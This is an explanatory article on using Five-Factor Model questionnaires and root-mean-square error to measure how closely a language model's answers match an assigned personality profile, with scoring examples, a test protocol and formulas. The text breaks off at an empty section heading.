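# Trait-score error and the Five-Factor Model: measuring personality-like profiles in language models

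## The Five-Factor Model, its questionnaires and the error score

Trait-score error measures how much a language model's answers to a personality questionnaire differ from the personality a researcher wanted the model to show. The questionnaires come from human psychology and are usually built on the Five-Factor Model, also called the Big Five, which describes a person by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

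Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be highly extraverted and slightly disorganised. On a scale from 0 to 100, the targets might be 90 for extraversion, 40 for conscientiousness and a neutral 50 for the other three traits. The developer then gives the model a list of statements, such as "Take charge" or "Leave my belongings around", and the model rates how well each one fits from 1 to 5. A published scoring key converts the ratings into trait scores, which might be 81 for extraversion, 58 for conscientiousness, 56 for openness, 70 for agreeableness and 35 for neuroticism. Extraversion is close to its target, but conscientiousness is above 50 instead of below it, agreeableness is too high and neuroticism is too low. Trait-score root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared difference between the measured and target trait scores. In this example, it is about 15 points.

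Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, ran this kind of test on three open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, with 25 random target profiles. When they wrote the target scores into the prompt, the error was between 18.0 and 25.4 points, depending on the model. Answering 50 for everything would give an expected error of 28.9. Their own method, which trains a small network to feed the profile into the model, reduced the error to between 8.9 and 12.4.

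### Where the five traits come from

The Five-Factor Model grew out of the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in social life have become words in ordinary language, so a list of those words roughly describes personality. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces the work that followed. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert took from an unabridged English dictionary almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. About 4,500 of them named traits. Raymond Cattell cut these to 35 variables, largely because factor analysis of a larger set was impractical in the 1940s. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples and found five recurring factors. Cattell's choice of variables might have produced this result, but Lewis Goldberg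 later found the same five factors in self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives.

A factor is a statistical summary of ratings that rise and fall together across people. Raters describe many people on many adjectives, and the analyst computes the correlation between every pair of adjectives. People rated high on "talkative" also tend to be rated high on "assertive" and "energetic" and low on "quiet". Factor analysis then finds a small number of dimensions that reproduce most of these correlations. Each adjective has a loading on each dimension, which in the simplest case is its correlation with that dimension. In one dataset that John and colleagues present, ten psychologists described each of 280 people, and "talkative" loaded .85 on extraversion while "quiet" loaded −.83.

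A researcher names each factor by reading the words with high loadings and choosing a label, so the labels vary. McCrae and John (1992) attribute some of this variation to historical accident. The fifth factor has been called culture, intellect and openness, and what some authors call emotional stability is neuroticism with the scale reversed. The reversal matters in practice because a target of 80 for neuroticism is a target of 20 for emotional stability.

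Separate research using questionnaires arrived at much the same five traits. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae had an inventory of neuroticism, extraversion and openness, called "NEO" after the traits' initials. In 1983 they noticed that these resembled three of the five traits from lexical research, and they added scales for the other two. Strictly, "Big Five" refers to the lexical model and "Five-Factor Model" to the questionnaire one, but many psychologists use the names interchangeably. The five-factor structure replicates well in Germanic languages. In other languages the evidence is more mixed and is weakest for the fifth factor, and some reanalyses suggest a sixth trait of honesty and humility.

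The five factors describe how people differ but do not by themselves explain why. If "extraverted" merely summarises what Paul usually does, then saying that Paul goes to parties because he is extraverted is circular. Costa and McCrae treat the five traits as causal dispositions with a biological basis, citing their heritability. Most lexical researchers take no position. John and colleagues regard the nature of a trait as an open empirical question, and researchers can compute a score without settling it. The factors came from comparing many people with one another, and there are serious doubts about whether language models vary along the same five dimensions.

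### Domains and facets

The five broad traits are called domains. The definitions below follow John and colleagues. The everyday examples are behaviors whose self-reported frequency correlated with questionnaire scores in a sample of 375 undergraduates.

| Domain | What it covers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of a person's mental life and experience | Learning something purely for the enjoyment of it |
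| Conscientiousness | Impulse control that helps with tasks and goals: planning, following rules, putting off rewards | Turning up early or on time (low scorers let the dirty dishes pile up) |
| Extraversion | An energetic approach to people and the world: sociability, activity, assertiveness, good spirits | Introducing oneself to strangers at a party |
| Agreeableness | A warm and cooperative stance towards others, as against an antagonistic one | Consoling an upset friend |
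| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension, as against an even temper | Getting upset when somebody is angry with one |

Each domain contains narrower traits called facets. In the revised NEO inventory of 1992 every domain has six. Those of extraversion are below, each with a matching statement from a public-domain questionnaire that Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, developed:

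- warmth ("Make friends easily")
- gregariousness ("Love large parties")
- assertiveness ("Take charge")
- activity ("Am always busy")
- excitement-seeking ("Seek adventure")
- positive emotions ("Radiate joy")

A domain score averages over these, so a cheerful party-goer who never leads anything and a commanding loner can both come out as moderately extraverted. The borders between domains are also less clear than the table suggests. The NEO inventory files warmth under extraversion, whereas the lexical researchers put it under agreeableness. In Johnson's own data, the four assertiveness items were more closely related to the conscientiousness factor than to the extraversion factor. A persona meant to be assertive may therefore also change the model's score in a second domain, which need not be a fault in the model.

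### The main inventories

An inventory is a standard questionnaire with a published scoring key, and its statements are called items. Four inventories recur in work on language models.

| Inventory | Items | Items per domain | Facets | Items per facet | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPI | 10 | 2 | none | – | 1–7 |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | 15 | 4 | 1–5 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 24 | 30 | 4 | 1–5 |
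| IPIP-NEO-300 | 300 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1–5 |

The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) is for when there is no time for a longer questionnaire. Each item is a pair of adjectives, such as "Extraverted, enthusiastic". Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, substantially revised the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and gave it three facets per domain. The BFI-2's official page, *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, permits personal and research use and offers the scoring key and shorter forms.

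The two longest inventories draw on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of items. Goldberg built the 300-item version to match the facets of the revised NEO inventory. Johnson shortened it by repeatedly dropping the item that agreed least with the rest of its facet until each facet had four, then replacing near-duplicates. The average internal consistency of a facet (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items agree more closely) fell modestly, from .82 to .75, in large Internet samples. *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) provides the scoring key for both lengths.

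Shorter questionnaires also give coarser scores. Changing one TIPI answer by one step moves the domain score by about 8 points out of 100, compared with about 1 point on the IPIP-NEO-120.

### Scoring a scale by hand

Questionnaires include forward-keyed items, where agreement means more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement means less. The scorer has to flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before averaging, by subtracting each answer from 6 on a five-point scale or from 8 on a seven-point scale.

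Johnson's assertiveness scale has three forward-keyed items and one reverse-keyed item. Suppose a model gives these ratings, with 5 as the strongest agreement:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take charge | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Try to lead others | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Take control of things | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for others to lead the way | reverse | 2 | 4 |

The scored answers add up to 17, and the mean is 17/4 = 4.25. To put that on the 0–100 scale, subtract the lowest possible answer and divide by the width of the scale:

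100 × (4.25 − 1) / 4 = 81.25

If the scorer had forgotten to flip the last item, the mean would have been 3.75 and the converted score 68.75. The scoring alone would have caused that 12.5-point error. Domain scores are calculated the same way but average more items.

For a seven-point scale, the divisor is 6. The scoring instructions in *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* give the example of a person who answers 5 to "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and 2 to "Reserved, quiet". Reversing the second answer gives 6, so the mean is 5.5 and the converted score is 75. The TIPI key also reverses "Anxious, easily upset", so a higher score on that scale means a calmer person, and the converted score must be subtracted from 100 before it is compared with a neuroticism target.

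If a respondent agrees with every item, their score on each trait depends on the share of its items that are forward-keyed. In the IPIP-NEO-120, 75% of the extraversion items are forward-keyed but only 29% of the agreeableness items are. Answering 5 to every item therefore gives an extraversion score of 75 and an agreeableness score of 29, which looks like the real profile of a brash person. Johnson deliberately left the imbalance in because he had seen little convincing evidence that such response habits matter much in people. That assumption needs to be tested separately for language models.

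A converted score of 75 is three-quarters of the way from the lowest possible answer to the highest. It is commonly misread as "higher than 75% of people". If people average 3.2 on the five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is realistic for several of the traits, a converted score of 75 is higher than roughly 87% of them. Some papers report percentiles and others report converted scores, and both run from 0 to 100.

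### What researchers use the error for

Researchers most often use the error score to check whether a model has adopted a persona, a character it is told or trained to act as. The FATE-5 experiments use it this way. *PsyAgent* (2026) computes the same error on a percentile scale from answers to the IPIP-NEO-120, and cautions that the result is a proxy tied to one testing procedure.

Other researchers test whether simulated survey respondents resemble the people they stand in for. *The Personality Trap* (2026) compares generated populations with the personality scores used to create them, using RMSE and mean absolute error (the average size of the errors). The deviations were small in practical terms, but paired comparisons of each simulated person with their source showed statistically significant differences. Comparisons of whole populations often did not, so a simulated sample can have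 the right averages even when its individual members don't match their sources.

The most demanding use of the error score is to compare a model with one real person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in the BFI-2 as each person. They report mean absolute error rather than RMSE, but the logic is the same. They concluded that the models do not consistently reproduce how specific people answer.

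That study also shows why a default profile and an assigned profile need separate treatment. A default profile is the set of trait scores a model's answers produce when nobody has given it a persona. An assigned profile is the set they produce after someone has, whether through trait scores in a prompt, a biography, a person's writings or training. When Di Cursi and colleagues withheld the posts and asked the items one at a time, two of the models missed people's openness by 0.47 points on the five-point scale. GPT-4 with the posts missed by 0.50. The small error without the posts probably came from a chance match between the default profile and the sample, since the people in the sample scored high on openness (the median was 4.25) and models tend to do so by default.

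A model's default profile can also vary with the questionnaire. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a default extraversion for Qwen-2.5-7B of 47.5 on a 50-item IPIP inventory and 66.7 on the IPIP-NEO-120, with wide variation across versions of each questionnaire. This is a reason to distrust statements such as "Qwen is an extravert". But it is weak evidence about whether Qwen can follow an instruction to be one, and success at following that instruction would be equally weak evidence about Qwen's default. A default profile also has no target, so an error score for it is meaningful only if the researcher has chosen a person or population to compare it with.

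### Why "personality-like"

Careful authors write that a model shows a personality-like profile, or personality-like patterns, because the score records which numbers the model gave to which statements. For people, there is outside evidence that the scores reflect more than questionnaire answers. In a sample of 160 volunteers, Johnson found that domain scores on the IPIP-NEO-300 correlated .39 on average with ratings by acquaintances. Similar evidence is needed for models. The measurement also doesn't require any assumption about whether a model has experiences. Rating "Often feel blue" as 4 raises a model's neuroticism score, but the rating alone is no evidence either way.

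To create training data for FATE-5, Cho and colleagues needed questionnaire answers for arbitrary trait profiles, which no human had supplied, so they used the scoring key to work backwards from target scores to answers. For a trait target of 75 on a five-point inventory, the rule gives 4 to every forward-keyed item and 2 to every reverse-keyed one. A few lines of code that followed this rule for evenly spread targets would have an RMSE of about 7 points, purely from rounding. That is lower than any language model in their comparison achieved, so a low RMSE alone does not show that a system has a personality. A language model's task is harder than the code's, because the model has no key and must work out from the wording which trait a statement concerns and whether agreement raises or lowers the score.

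## Setting a target profile and giving the questionnaire to a model

Measuring an assigned profile requires choosing the targets, a questionnaire, and how to describe the persona, present the items to the model, and convert its replies into numbers. Papers make these choices differently, which is one reason their error scores are hard to compare. Measurements of a default profile depend on the same choices, except for the targets and the persona.

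### Choosing the targets

Evenly spread random profiles test whether a method can reach any point on the scale. Cho and colleagues chose their 25 profiles this way, so an openness of 4 was as likely as an openness of 54. This suits a developer whose users can set each trait wherever they like. It is a poor guide to performance on ordinary people, who rarely sit at the ends of the scale. A human standard deviation of 0.7 on a five-point scale is 17.5 points out of 100, whereas evenly spread targets have one of 28.9. (The spread of the targets also sets the baseline for judging the error.)

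Cho and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which they moved one trait's target from 0 to 100, held the others at 50, and correlated the target with the measured score. A high correlation shows that the measured score rises with the target, but the score can still be far from it. With target scores in the prompt, Llama-3-8B reached a correlation of 0.93 on this test but had an error of 20.7 points on the random profiles.

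Real people's scores are the right targets when the model is supposed to stand in for particular people. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) used the profiles of 471 British and American adults. Real profiles contain only trait combinations that somebody has, but they also contain the questionnaire's measurement error, which no model can be expected to match. The study's inventory had ten items, two per trait, so a person's score could only move in steps of 12.5 points out of 100. The person and the model should answer the same inventory, or some of the trait-score error will come from the change of questionnaire.

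Synthetic profiles are useful when a researcher wants more simulated people than there were participants, or cannot reuse the participants' records. Drawing each trait separately would destroy the correlations between traits, so Weatherhead and colleagues used a Gaussian copula to build a bank of 5,000 profiles. The method converts each trait to a bell-shaped scale by rank, estimates the correlations on that scale, draws new profiles with the same correlations, and converts them back to the original distributions. The extra layer cost little accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and numerical personas, the root-mean-square error was 0.53 for real profiles and 0.56 for synthetic ones. (The personas also specified two traits outside the Big Five, so these figures may not be for the Big Five alone.)

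Targets stated as percentiles also depend on a comparison group. *PsyAgent* scores answers using norms for a 25-year-old man, and the same answers would give different percentiles against norms for another age group or sex.

### Domains or facets, and how many items

Five domain targets are enough for most purposes, although different mixes of facets can produce the same domain score. If the mix matters, the persona has to specify the facets and the inventory has to measure each one with at least four items.

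Short inventories save money but give noisier scores. Suppose a model's answer to a typical item varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. If the items vary independently, the standard deviation of a domain score is 10 divided by the square root of the number of items in that domain. The table also gives the number of requests needed for 40 profiles and 8 runs if each item is sent in its own request.

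| Inventory | Items per domain | Standard deviation of a domain score | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPI | 2 | 7.1 | 3,200 |
| BFI-2 | 12 | 2.9 | 19,200 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 24 | 2.0 | 38,400 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 60 | 1.3 | 96,000 |

Assuming that item errors are independent is optimistic, because a change of wording can shift many answers in the same direction, and adding items does not remove this shared error. Di Cursi and colleagues tried inventories from 10 to 300 items and, consistent with the trend in the table, found that error tended to be larger and more variable on the shortest, though not for every model and trait. They chose the BFI-2 as a compromise, which seems right for most work.

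If the method trains the model on questionnaire answers, the test should use a different inventory. Cho and colleagues trained on the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120 and tested on the TIPI and the BFI-2. The separation is useful but incomplete, since the BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI.

### Describing the persona

The simplest persona is a list of scores, which is exact and easy to write and reproduce. Many prompts add words to the numbers, and the words can contradict them. One prompt in Cho and colleagues' paper sets agreeableness at 45 out of 100, labels it moderate, and then describes the person as skeptical, competitive and less inclined to compromise. A model that follows the description will score well below 45.

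**Graded adjectives.** In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) set traits at nine levels using 104 trait adjectives. Words are closer than numbers to the way people describe one another, but they are coarser. Nine evenly spaced levels are 12.5 points apart, so rounding alone gives an error of about 3.6 points on evenly spread targets. Weatherhead and colleagues found that switching from numbers to words with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the error from 0.53 to 0.61 on real profiles and from 0.56 to 0.63 on synthetic ones. The error varied more between models, from 0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.69 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on the same synthetic profiles in numerical form.

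A target profile can be given to the model as a biography. In *PsyAgent*, a model first turns the target scores into a first-person paragraph of 120 to 200 words, with no numbers or trait names. The same paragraph then goes into the prompt for every item. This is a harder test, because the model has to infer the traits from a life story. But if the error is large, the paragraph may not have conveyed the profile, or the model may have failed to act on it. Saving the paragraphs lets a person check whether they convey the profile. A related option is to build the persona from interview material. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) reports that a structured personality interview made the variation in simulated personality data more like that in human data.

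A person's own writing is the natural choice for imitating that individual, but it is also the hardest to use. Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models an average of about 870 words of Facebook posts per person. Longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error, and one model, Gemma, returned invalid output once the text passed roughly 3,500 words. As a control, they gave the models the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then beat the simple baselines on extraversion and neuroticism for low, middling and high scorers, while the three smaller models did so less convincingly. If a model does well with the scores but badly with the posts, it has trouble inferring the personality, not expressing it.

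A developer can also train the model itself towards a target profile. Ishikura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM*, fine-tuned four models on the chat dialogues of 20 Japanese speakers and compared the models' trait scores with the speakers' own. When the errors are converted to a 0–100 scale, training on the plain dialogues lowered GPT-4o-mini's error from about 19.7 to 18.0 points and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from about 18.3 to 19.7. The error also fell for Gemma and rose for Llama. The untrained models had no information about the speakers, so each gave the same default profile for all of them. In two of the four cases, that default was closer to the speakers' scores than the profile of the model trained on their conversations. A test of a trained persona therefore needs the untrained model's scores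 on the same questionnaire for comparison.

### Putting the items to the model

The cleanest method is to give each item in a fresh conversation, repeating the persona each time, so that neither earlier answers nor item order can affect the results. This takes one request per item. Sending the whole questionnaire in one request is far cheaper, but a long prompt can exceed the model's input limit, and the model may attend less to each item or stop early. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that DeepSeek returned about 50 answers and ChatGPT at most 101 when sent all 120 items of the IPIP-NEO at once. The study therefore split the inventory into six groups of 20.

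Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt, rather than one item per prompt, can change a study's conclusion. In the experiments of Di Cursi and colleagues, a person's posts helped most clearly when the whole questionnaire was in one prompt, where Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 on the five-point scale. With one item per prompt, the gains were generally smaller. For example, GPT-4's error on the same trait fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

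A third arrangement gives the items one at a time but keeps the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. *CAPE* (2025) argues that clearing the conversation after each question is unrealistic because people use chatbots in conversations. This is a good argument if the aim is to predict how a deployed product will behave, but a weaker one if the aim is to test whether a persona prompt works, because the model can keep its answers consistent by copying its earlier ones.

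Conversation before the questionnaire may also affect scores, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-reports changed by 0.2 points or less on average between the 6th and 18th turns. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores on a symptom questionnaire rose over nine neutral exchanges for four of the five models.

Wording needs as much care as order. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reported that the same model's scores differed significantly across three equivalent prompts, and also when the answer options were reversed. No phrasing is safest for every model. When Cho and colleagues asked conversationally instead of demanding a single digit, the correlation between target and score for prompted personas rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on Llama but fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on OLMo. To deal with this, Ishikura and colleagues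 used eight versions of every prompt and averaged the errors. They varied whether the statement or the scale came first, whether the options had numbers or letters, and whether the scale began with agreement or disagreement. Reversing the scale also helps expose response bias, a tendency to pick one end of the scale whatever the item says.

### Reading the answer

Token probabilities are the most direct way to read an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Serapio-García and colleagues chose the permitted answer with the highest probability, so every item got a valid answer. A researcher could also take the average weighted by probability. If the options 1 to 5 have probabilities of .05, .10, .15, .45 and .25, the top answer is 4 and the weighted average is 3.75. However, some providers do not release these probabilities, and the method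 is poorly suited to models that reason at length before answering.

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then extract the rating from it. The *PsyAgent* experiments ask for a single digit, cut the reply off after four tokens and take the first digit from 1 to 5. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a structured answer field and, if that fails, the last valid number in the reply. Either rule can misread free text. Taking the first digit would turn "On a scale of 1 to 5, I'd say 4" into a 1, and taking the last number would turn "4 out of 5" into a 5. It is safer to accept only replies in the exact format and count everything else as unreadable.

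Unreadable answers then need a rule. *PsyAgent* records them as 3, the neutral answer. This looks harmless but pulls every score towards the middle. If a fraction *f* of a trait's answers are unreadable and the rest would give a score of *m*, the measured score is

(1 − *f*) × *m* + *f* × 50

A score of 90 becomes 89.2 if 2% of answers are unreadable and 80.8 if 23% are. A model that never gave a readable answer would score exactly 50 on every trait, and on evenly spread targets its error would be about the same as that of several trained methods that Cho and colleagues tested. The effect is small in *PsyAgent*, where between 0.09% and 1.91% of answers were unreadable, depending on the model.

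Failure rates can be much higher, and they depend on the prompt. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave a social survey to a Llama model and found that 99.99% of answers were readable when the prompt was in the first person, but only 77.28% when it was in the third person. Scoring the unreadable answers as neutral would have made the third-person personas look more moderate for reasons unrelated to personality.

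Other researchers leave the gaps open. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) allows up to five attempts per item, then marks the answer as missing, scores the trait from the remaining items and reports the missing rate. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) drops any persona that still lacks an answer. Scoring from the remaining items seems the best default, but it can mislead if the model refuses similar items. For example, a model may decline the statements about feeling sad because they don't apply to an AI system, but answer the ones about staying calm. A good safeguard is to calculate the result twice, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does, once without the invalid answers and once with each counted as a failure. For a trait score, the equivalent is to fill every gap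 with the lowest possible answer, then with the highest. If one item out of 12 is missing, the two scores differ by 8.3 points.

### How far scores move between runs

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports PERSIST, the largest study of this instability. The researchers collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The full list has 29 models, including two closed Claude models used only in the reasoning tests. The questionnaires were the 44-item BFI and a 27-item test of three antisocial traits. The researchers put the items in 250 random orders and, separately, wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. In the standard set-up, the model answered one item at a time with its earlier answers in view. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its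 words, to 0 except in the reasoning tests, so most of the variation came from changes to the prompt and not from chance.

Tosato and colleagues mainly measure the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. It fell as models grew, but stayed above 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with over 400 billion parameters. For a single answer, 0.3 is equivalent to 7.5 points on a 0–100 scale. A domain score averages eight to ten BFI items, so its standard deviation would be about 2.5 points if the items varied independently and up to 7.5 if they varied together. Larger models also gave more extreme answers. Tosato and colleagues note that answers near the end of the scale have less room to vary, so this may explain some of the apparent gain in stability.

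Two expected remedies did not work reliably:

- **Reasoning.** Letting models reason before answering generally increased the variation, and GPT-OSS varied more at each higher level of reasoning effort. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model produces a different justification each time and follows it to a different answer. In most of the models that they could check, reasoning also made the model more certain of each individual answer, so high certainty within one run is no evidence of stability.
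- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier answers in view made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the larger ones more so. The second result rests on only four models.

In those four larger models, paraphrasing the items produced more variation than reordering them. The difference was not significant in the smaller models. Replacing human-specific items such as "Is depressed, blue" with versions suited to a chatbot made no significant difference. A Buddhist monk persona reduced the variation, while a schizophrenia persona increased it.

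In the study by Tosato and colleagues, reordering the items introduced variation only when the model could see its earlier answers. A researcher can remove that source of variation by using a fresh conversation for each item, though sensitivity to wording remains. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one the paper draws, which is that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

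### How many runs, and what to report

Repeating an identical prompt can make a measurement look far more stable than it is. Di Cursi and colleagues got nearly identical results from repeated runs at temperature 0. In the eating-disorder simulations, 30% of the combinations of item and condition gave the same score in all 50 runs. Neither result shows whether rewording the question would change the scores.

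A little algebra gives a rule. Suppose that a trait score varies between prompt versions with standard deviation *v*, and between repeats of one version with standard deviation *r*. With *F* versions and *R* repeats of each, the standard error of the average score is

√(*v*²/*F* + *r*²/(*F* × *R*))

Suppose *v* = 6, *r* = 3 and the budget is 20 runs. Running one version of the prompt 20 times gives a standard error of 6.0 points, but the researcher would report 0.7 because they would see only the variation between repeats. Running 20 versions once each gives a standard error of 1.5. Every run should therefore use a new version of the prompt, and a new item order if the model can see its earlier answers.

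The number of runs depends on the precision required. If a pilot shows a standard deviation of *s* between runs and the researcher wants a standard error of *e*, the number needed is (*s*/*e*)². For example, a standard deviation of 6 points and a target standard error of 2 points would require nine runs.

Averaging scores across runs also lowers the error score, so a report has to state whether the averaging came before or after the error was calculated. If a trait's average score is 10 points off target and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6, the error is √(10² + 6²) = 11.7 for single runs and √(10² + 6²/9) = 10.2 for a nine-run average. The average describes the persona prompt better, but the single-run figure is closer to what one user would encounter.

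Forty profiles with eight runs each give 320 rows of data but only 40 independent targets, because repeated runs of a profile share the same target. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that treating such rows as independent exaggerates statistical significance, and recommends averaging within each cluster (here, the runs of one profile) or using methods that account for the clustering.

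### A sample protocol

This protocol tests whether a prompt can give a model an assigned five-domain profile. It needs about 24,500 short requests. The numbers of profiles and runs are reasonable starting points rather than established standards.

1. **Record the set-up.** Write down the provider, exact model version, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit. Use the settings of the intended product, or the provider's defaults if there is none. Save every prompt and raw reply.

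2. **Draw the targets.** Generate 40 profiles, with each trait drawn evenly from 0 to 100, and save the random seed. To simulate real people, substitute their BFI-2 scores.

3. **Prepare the BFI-2.** Load the 60 items and the official key, and write each item as a full first-person sentence. Test the scoring code before using it. A sheet of all 3s should give 50 on every domain. So should a sheet of all 5s, because half of each domain's items are reverse-keyed.

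4. **Write the persona.** Use the same text for every profile and change only the numbers: "You are a person with the following personality scores. On each scale, 0 is the lowest possible questionnaire score, 50 is the middle and 100 is the highest. Openness: 75. Conscientiousness: 20. Extraversion: 60. Agreeableness: 45. Neuroticism: 30. Answer as this person."

5. **Write eight versions of the question.** The basic version is: "Statement: [item]. How well does this describe you? 1 = disagree strongly, 2 = disagree a little, 3 = neutral, 4 = agree a little, 5 = agree strongly. Reply with one digit only." Make the others by putting the scale before the statement, replacing the digits with the letters A to E, and reversing the scale, in every combination.

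6. **Run the main test.** For each profile, go through the inventory eight times, once with each version. Give every item in a fresh conversation that starts with the persona. This takes 40 × 8 × 60 = 19,200 requests.

7. **Measure the default profile.** Repeat the eight runs with no persona, which takes 480 requests. Report these scores separately from the main results.

8. **Check the effect of conversation.** Take 10 of the profiles and give the items one after another in a single conversation, with the earlier answers in view. Use all eight versions and shuffle the items afresh for each run. This takes 4,800 requests.

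9. **Read the answers.** Accept a reply only if it consists of one permitted digit or letter. Otherwise try again, up to five attempts in all. At temperature 0 a retry will usually return the same text, so add a fixed reminder of the format and record that it was used. If all five attempts fail, leave the answer missing. Never enter a 3.

10. **Score the runs.** Convert letters to digits and undo any reversal of the scale, then flip the reverse-keyed items. Average the valid answers in each domain and convert the result to 0–100. If more than two of a domain's 12 answers are missing, mark that domain score as missing.

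11. **Check the spread.** For each profile and trait, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. A standard deviation of 6 gives a standard error of 2.1. If the typical standard error is above 3, write more versions of the question and run those.

12. **Report the results.** For each trait, give the typical and the largest standard deviation between runs, the number of retries, and the share of answers still missing. Give the error for single runs and for eight-run averages, and calculate any confidence interval by resampling whole profiles. Report the single-conversation results beside the main ones for the same 10 profiles.

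## Computing the error and choosing what to compare it with

One line of code can compute the error from the target scores and the measured scores, both on the 0–100 scale. Deciding whether that error is good takes more work, because the same error can be impressive for one set of targets and worse than a constant guess for another.

### The formulas

Let *t* be a target score and *p* the measured score for the same trait. For one profile of five traits:

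RMSE = √(Σ(*p* − *t*)² / 5)

Mean absolute error = Σ|*p* − *t*| / 5

Here Σ means adding up over the five traits. For example:

| | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 55 |
| Measured | 60 | 50 | 35 | 70 | 50 |
| Difference | −10 | 10 | 15 | −10 | −5 |
| Squared difference | 100 | 100 | 225 | 100 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 550. Dividing by 5 gives 110, and the square root of that is 10.5. The absolute differences add up to 50, so the mean absolute error is 10.

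With *N* profiles, the sum covers every trait of every profile and the divisor is 5*N*, or 30*N* if the profiles use 30 facets instead of five traits.

Personality researchers have long used this quantity. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, proposed comparing two profiles by the sum of their squared differences, which is the 550 above. They also advised reading any such index as a relative measure, not an absolute one.

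Pooling the squared errors of many profiles gives a different number from averaging each profile's RMSE. If one profile has an RMSE of 5 and another has 25, the average is 15, but pooling gives √((5² + 25²)/2) = 18.0. The pooled figure is always at least as large as the average, and the gap grows when a method's accuracy varies more between profiles. Pooling is the better default because the baselines and the decomposition below assume it. A researcher who averages instead must also average the baseline's RMSE across profiles. For evenly spread targets, always answering 50 gives a pooled error of 28.9 but an average profile error of about 28.2.

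*A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) is a good example of how to report RMSE. It specifies that its RMSE is the square root of the average of users' mean squared errors, not the average of their RMSEs. Averaging within each user first gives users equal weight, however many ratings they have. The same choice about weighting arises in personality measurement when some profiles have missing domain scores.

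Statistics reported together can also come from different levels of averaging. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the trait scores that two language models gave to the same dialogues. It calculates the RMSE from averages over 20 dialogues but the correlation from single dialogues. Averaging 20 dialogues shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 4.5, so the RMSE is a poor measure of how far the two models disagree on one dialogue.

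### RMSE or mean absolute error

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Suppose one model misses all five traits by 10 points, while another gets four exactly right and misses the fifth by 50. Both have a mean absolute error of 10, but their RMSEs are 10 and 22.4. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, RMSE is about 25% higher than mean absolute error. A much larger gap usually means a few misses are very large.

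Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. The model with the lowest RMSE is the most likely one when errors follow a normal distribution, and the same is true of MAE when errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Hodson also warns that reporting both can confuse readers, since the two are not independent evidence.

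RMSE seems better than mean absolute error as the main measure of trait-score error. A BFI-2 domain score averages 12 answers, which makes at least the random part of its error roughly normal, and squared error can be separated into parts due to different faults. Mean absolute error is still worth including in the table because some papers report only that.

Di Cursi and colleagues left out RMSE for a different reason, which is that they reported mean absolute error separately for low, middle and high scorers, and this shows large misses more directly. That breakdown is worth copying whichever measure a researcher prefers. For example, GPT-4's openness error of 0.50 on the five-point scale combined errors of about 1.1 for the lowest quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter.

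### What a constant answer would score

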